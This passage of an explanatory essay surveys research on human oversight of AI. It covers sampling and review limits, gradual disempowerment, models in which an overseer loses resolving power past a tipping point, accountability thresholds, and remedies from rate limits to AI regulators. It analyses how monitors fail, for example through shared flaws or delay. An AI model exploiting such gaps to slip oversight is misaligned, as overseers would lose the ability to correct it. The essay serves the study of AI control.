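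Sampling is another way to deal with volume. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions out of 100,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 1%. Factories have long accepted batches of parts on this basis. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 errors, which may be fine if they are spelling mistakes in internal notes. If a single action among the 100,000 deletes a customer database, the sample has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and even then the reviewer would find it too late. Sampling therefore suits common, reversible errors, while rare, irreversible ones need a check before every action.

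Neither method solves the problem of a reviewer who can't tell whether the work is right. Mathematics has a partial solution in proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a proof. A person can rely on an AI system's checked proof without following the argument, as long as they confirm that it proves the theorem they meant. Nobody can define a correct loan decision, diagnosis or law precisely enough for a program to check it.

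## Proposals for keeping human control, and the models behind them

The reviewers at that software company could still reject any change, but they examined a shrinking share of the changes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how whole societies could end up in a similar position without any AI system seizing power.

### Why institutions answer to people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to run them. A government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm has to offer wages that workers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit pressure matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without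 it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, the share of GDP paid in wages shrinks, and so does workers' influence over what the economy produces. This can happen while people get richer. If output grows fivefold and the wage share falls from 60% to 15%, total wages rise by a quarter, but workers' share of income falls by three-quarters. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

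Competition pushes in this direction, because a firm that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Each remedy also depends on systems under the same pressure. A government could tax AI profits and share them out, but the companies could use their profits to lobby against it. A state that relied on such taxes would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Oil states are a partial test of this last point. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments living on oil income have often neglected their citizens. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive income that needs few workers. Norway still relies on its citizens in the rest of its economy, however, so it is weak evidence about a state that needs almost nobody.

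*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and data centres need working states, markets and supply chains. A society in serious decline might stop building AI before it had handed over control, though that would also be a bad outcome.

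### What it means to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. This requires four things:

- The person or group can set goals and change them.
- A working loop senses what is happening, decides and intervenes.
- The loop has requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.

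Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by fake AI-generated evidence would fail the third requirement even if no AI system had a goal involving them.

Humanity meets these requirements only loosely. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing and imitating each other. It does sometimes close a feedback loop, as when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues worry that AI now filters the arguments from which shared goals emerge. They cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. People influenced this way may still reach their goals, but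 somebody else has helped shape those goals.

The definition works better as a checklist than as a measure because Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context. Two analysts could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a government is in control. Chin and colleagues advise making failures recoverable instead of trying to prevent them all.

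### A second stable state

In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) study whether a failure is recoverable. They treat loss of control as a fall from one stable state into another. In their model, an overseer needs resolving power (the number of kinds of behaviour it can tell apart), independence (the ability to act against the interests of whatever it supervises) and a short delay. Resolving power, counted in bits, must at least equal the AI system's variety, log₂(1 + MS), where M is the number of kinds of task the system may do and S is the share of them it can do.

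Their equation tracks resolving power. Rewritten slightly, with V for the overseer's bits, it is

dV/dt = investment − μV − γV, where the last term applies only when V is below the system's variety

The rate μ covers ordinary losses, such as staff leaving and standards drifting. The rate γ is an extra loss that sets in once the overseer can no longer keep up. (Li and Lu let it set in gradually instead of all at once.)

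Suppose an AI system can do all of its 1,023 permitted kinds of task, which gives it 10 bits of variety. Let μ be 10% a year and γ 20%, and let investment add 1.2 bits a year. An overseer with 12 bits loses 10% a year, or 1.2 bits, so it stays at 12. An overseer with 4 bits loses 30% a year, which is also 1.2 bits, so it stays at 4. The outcome therefore depends on where the overseer started. Investing just over 1 bit a year keeps an overseer above 10 bits if it starts there, but an overseer that has fallen below 10 needs more than 3 bits a year to climb back.

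The second state exists only because of γ. Without it, the overseer has one resting level, and restoring the budget always restores control. Li and Lu support γ with the finding that training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave more broadly, but this concerns the supervised system, not the supervisor. The drop in refusals among Claude Code's testers is more relevant, though tired people recover after a rest. Li and Lu say that nobody has yet found a deployed system that is both capable in their sense and past the point where oversight fails. The trap is therefore a testable consequence of their set-up. One test would be to check whether inspection offices that lose staff recover when their budgets are restored.

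### When nobody can take the blame

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask when people can still assign responsibility for what humans and AI systems do together. They start from four conditions: anyone responsible must have contributed to the outcome, nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to foresee the outcome justifies, somebody bears a real share, and the shares add up to the whole.

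They prove that no way of assigning responsibility to individuals meets all four conditions if people and AI systems react to each other in a loop and the AI systems' *compound autonomy* exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such loop. Compound autonomy is the share of an AI system's actions that fall outside human approval, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's.

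For a doctor and an AI system that allocates ventilators, each reacting to the other, n = 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If 90% of the system's actions fall outside approval and its beliefs are 80% independent, its compound autonomy is 0.72, which is above the threshold. One would expect this threshold if each party could foresee at most 0.28 of the outcome, because two such shares add up to only 0.56. The theorem wouldn't apply if the system only carried out orders and the doctor never responded to what it did. Few workplaces are like that, so in practice the result depends mostly on the autonomy figure.

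Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated collectives. This confirms the algebra but does not show that any real hospital fits the definitions. Courts also routinely break the second condition, since strict liability makes companies pay even for harm they could not foresee. Chin and colleagues cite a German ruling of this sort, which holds a company liable for new statements that its AI generates. For cases above the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga propose shared responsibility. Even a perfect rule about blame would not give anyone control, though it would give companies a reason to seek it.

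### Late punishment and fragile trust

Delay can also cause trouble with no AI system in a supervisory role. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which a share x breaks the rules and an institution punishes according to figures that are Δ old:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the advantage of breaking the rules, C is the cost of punishment and p is the chance of receiving it, which rises with the share of rule-breakers that the institution sees. The population has a resting point x*, where expected punishment cancels the advantage. Small departures from it die away only if

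Δ < π / (2 C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*))

where p′ is how sharply the institution reacts. This is the gunner's delay limit again. If x* is one half, C is 1 and p′ is 2.5, the longest safe delay is about 2.5 units of time. An institution that reacts half as sharply can be twice as late.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents that reacted at once to the current level of alarm were stable in every run without delay, but once the delay reached eight steps, 96% of runs ended in "runaway", meaning large but bounded swings. Agents that learned from past punishments did better with long delays, with 66% of runs ending in runaway at 20 steps, but only about 42% of their runs were stable without delay. Agents with fixed behaviour never ran away, which was inevitable because they didn't react to anything.

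Itkin calls the simplified equation "a caricature, not a forecast". The formula follows from that equation, and the percentages describe programmed agents. The result that carries over to real institutions is the trade-off between speed and delay. Nobody has measured a, C or p′ for an actual regulator, so the eight steps cannot be converted into weeks.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) applies similar mathematics to public trust. In the model, people's trust in AI-run public services depends on their neighbours' trust and on recent controversies, and trust in turn affects how much attention a controversy gets. Whether a scandal fades depends on the strength of these links, not on the level of trust, so a trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable. This result comes from the choice of linear equations, because in any linear model the constants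 set the level and the coefficients set the stability. Surveys before and after real scandals would be needed to show whether trust behaves that way.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, sorted publicly documented failures of AI agents by whether they arose in a single agent, among interacting agents, in the human team or in day-to-day operation. They found that 82% involved more than one of these levels. None of the 22 monitoring tools they examined fully covered interactions among agents. These findings are empirical, but Telukunta and colleagues drew up the categories themselves, and companies don't publish all their failures.

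### Four ways to balance Ashby's inequality

Telukunta and colleagues turn Ashby's law into a test for oversight. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the variety that the agents produce at their busiest. Every proposal for keeping control changes one side of this inequality. In the earlier example, a hundred AI agents each ask one question a second with 1,000 possible answers. Answering them all takes about 1,000 bits per second, and one supervisor supplies about 10.

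| Remedy | Example | Bits per second needed | Bits per second supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One supervisor | 1,000 | 10 |
| Slow the system | Each agent asks once every 100 seconds | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow what it may do | Only yes-or-no questions | 100 | 10 |
| Widen human channels | A hundred supervisors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Let AI regulate | An AI system answers 99% of questions | 1,000 | 1,000, of which 10 from a person |

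#### Slowing the system

In Itkin's equation, a population that adapts half as fast can tolerate twice the delay, so slowing adaptation works as well as speeding up the institution. Chin and colleagues suggest a rate limit on AI recommendations for people whose beliefs are changing fast. That would slow the loop, but many people would not want a company or a state to have the power to decide when someone's views are changing too fast.

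The bigger difficulty is competition, because a firm that slows its own agents a hundredfold gives up most of their value. Circuit breakers work on stock exchanges because one authority can stop every trader at once, and AI developers have no such authority over them. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. A pause also helps only if people use it to hire supervisors or improve their tools.

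#### Narrowing what it may do

In Li and Lu's model, the maximum burden of oversight depends on how many kinds of task a system may do, not on how well it does them. This is encouraging, since a company or regulator can limit the number of permitted tasks. But variety grows with the logarithm of that number, so halving the 10 bits in the earlier example would require cutting 1,023 kinds of task to 31, a ban on 97% of them.

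Forbidding a short list of irreversible actions would probably do more for safety, with fewer drawbacks. Supervisors could then tolerate many kinds of mistake and concentrate on the rest. Chin and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations let AI set routine goals, which people can check quickly, but only advise on strategic ones. They also recommend expanding an AI system's duties step by step and moving it back when it does worse than what it replaced.

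The payments company Klarna had to step back in this way. It reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive promised to hire people again. The company could do this because trained people were still available, which may not be true after a decade of automation.

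#### Widening human channels

Taiwan has gone furthest in trying to give citizens a way to tell their government more than a vote can. In 2014 and 2015, after a minister asked for help, the civic technology community g0v started vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new laws. One of its main tools is Polis, an open-source program in which people post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They can't reply to statements, which removes much of the reward for provoking people. The software groups participants by how they voted and highlights the statements that win support in every group.

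Each vote on Polis carries at most 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), so someone who votes on 50 statements sends up to 79 bits. An election with eight candidates lets a voter send at most three bits, so with one election every four years, sending 79 bits would take more than a century. Polis also reduces thousands of votes to a few statements that a minister has time to read.

In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis to discuss Uber, which taxi drivers wanted banned. Participants began in opposing camps, but about 95% came to support a statement that the government should use the occasion to make taxis as good as Uber. New rules for app-based taxis followed in 2016, although Uber stayed in dispute with regulators and suspended its service for two months in 2017. By its own count in 2018, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 national issues, more than 80% of which had led to decisive government action. That is a good record, but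 the organisers judged which actions were decisive, and ministries chose which issues to send.

Participation is the weak point, since even the Uber discussion attracted at most a few thousand self-selected people in a country of 23 million. In 2024 the government tried to avoid this problem when it wanted advice on scam advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers to form a group that resembled the population. They deliberated online in small groups in March, and parliament passed a law against online fraud in July.

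Four months is very fast for passing a law but far too slow for supervising a trading program. Citizens gain control from the bits they send only if officials act on them, and the government has no duty to follow vTaiwan's conclusions. Under Taiwan's petition platform, Join, ministries have a small duty, because they must respond to any petition that collects 5,000 signatures within 60 days. Wider channels are therefore best for deciding the rules and do little to help supervise systems while they run.

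#### Letting AI act as the public's regulator

Edelman and colleagues want public institutions to be able to act as fast as AI systems do, too. They imagine a company whose AI system obtains permits for a building project before the many people it would displace can respond. They propose an AI representative that would immediately negotiate limits on the project, based on what residents value, and record its reasons so that people can check them.

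Such a representative has to know what residents value. Edelman and colleagues reject simple extrapolation from past preferences, because preferences can reflect addiction or social pressure and don't show why people hold them. They prefer *Moral Graph Elicitation*, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that situation, and the software combines their judgments into a graph. In a test on a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

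That figure is evidence, but only about fairness in one kind of question about a chatbot. Nobody has tested whether such a graph could guide a regulator through a case the participants never considered. Edelman and colleagues call this field mostly theoretical and leave open how an AI representative could stay democratic when it acts too fast for humans to oversee in real time.

The main objection is that control then depends on the amplifier. In the last row of the table, 990 of every 1,000 bits come from the AI regulator. The person's 10 bits are enough to choose the regulator and occasionally correct it, but only if the person can trust its description, as with Ashby's voltage stabiliser. A regulator that shares the flaws of the systems it supervises would fail to detect the problems those flaws cause. Shared flaws are quite possible, because Chin and colleagues report an estimate that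 three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to language models in late 2025. The regulator would also fail Li and Lu's test of independence if one of those companies had built both it and the system it supervises.

Checks on the regulator's average performance may not find such flaws. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, simulated a content moderator that sometimes mistook useful posts for dangerous ones. The total value of what users produced stayed at about 2.21 with or without these errors. But a score that combined the cost of enforcement with errors about the few users who connect separate communities rose from 0.039 without the errors to 0.088 with them. The model doesn't represent any actual platform, but the problem is the same as with the machine reader that misread one dialect. Auditors would have to check such groups separately. They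 would also need the power to replace the regulator, and a way of running things without it until a replacement is ready.

### Do people set the pace?

The need for these proposals depends on how fast AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They contrast this view with one they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published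 by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

The epidemic model's condition that growth rate times delay must stay below 1 can be roughly applied to regulating AI. If the number of decisions that AI makes in some field doubles every two years and a regulator takes one year to respond, the product is about 0.35, well below the limit. If the number doubles every six months, the product is about 1.4, and the regulator will always be behind. Kapoor and colleagues in effect expect most fields to look like the first case.

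Hospitals, courts and schools change slowly, partly because laws and professional rules require a person to sign. Requirements that slow AI down often also keep a person in charge. But managers can decide to remove a bottleneck. At the software company, human reviewers were holding up AI-written code, and within a year of the new target, more of it was going through without them.

Slow change also doesn't resolve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, since their scenario is already gradual. It would give people more time to notice the change and build the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues want, but each firm or ministry would still have a reason to drop the next human signature once its competitors had done so. The two sides may agree more than they seem to on this point, since a rule requiring everyone in an industry to keep the signature would serve both.
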